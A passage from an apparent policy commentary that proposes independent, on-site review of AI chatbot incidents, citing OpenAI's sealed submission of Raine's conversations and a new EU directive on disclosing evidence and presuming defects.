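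An independent reviewer could see what the public can't. Courts already allow something like this. Particle.news reports that OpenAI says it submitted Raine's full conversations under seal, so the judge can read them without making them public. But a lawsuit can take years, and most incidents never lead to one.

A regulator or an outside testing organisation could do the job much faster on the company's premises. The company would have to preserve the logs, model and instructions from the day of the incident. The reviewer, not the company, should choose which conversations to examine and should rerun the prompts. The company should be able to remove private or dangerous details from the published report but not change its conclusions.

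OpenAI could extend the work of the outside organisations it is letting into the company to cover incidents like these.

The new EU directive gives companies another reason to cooperate. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
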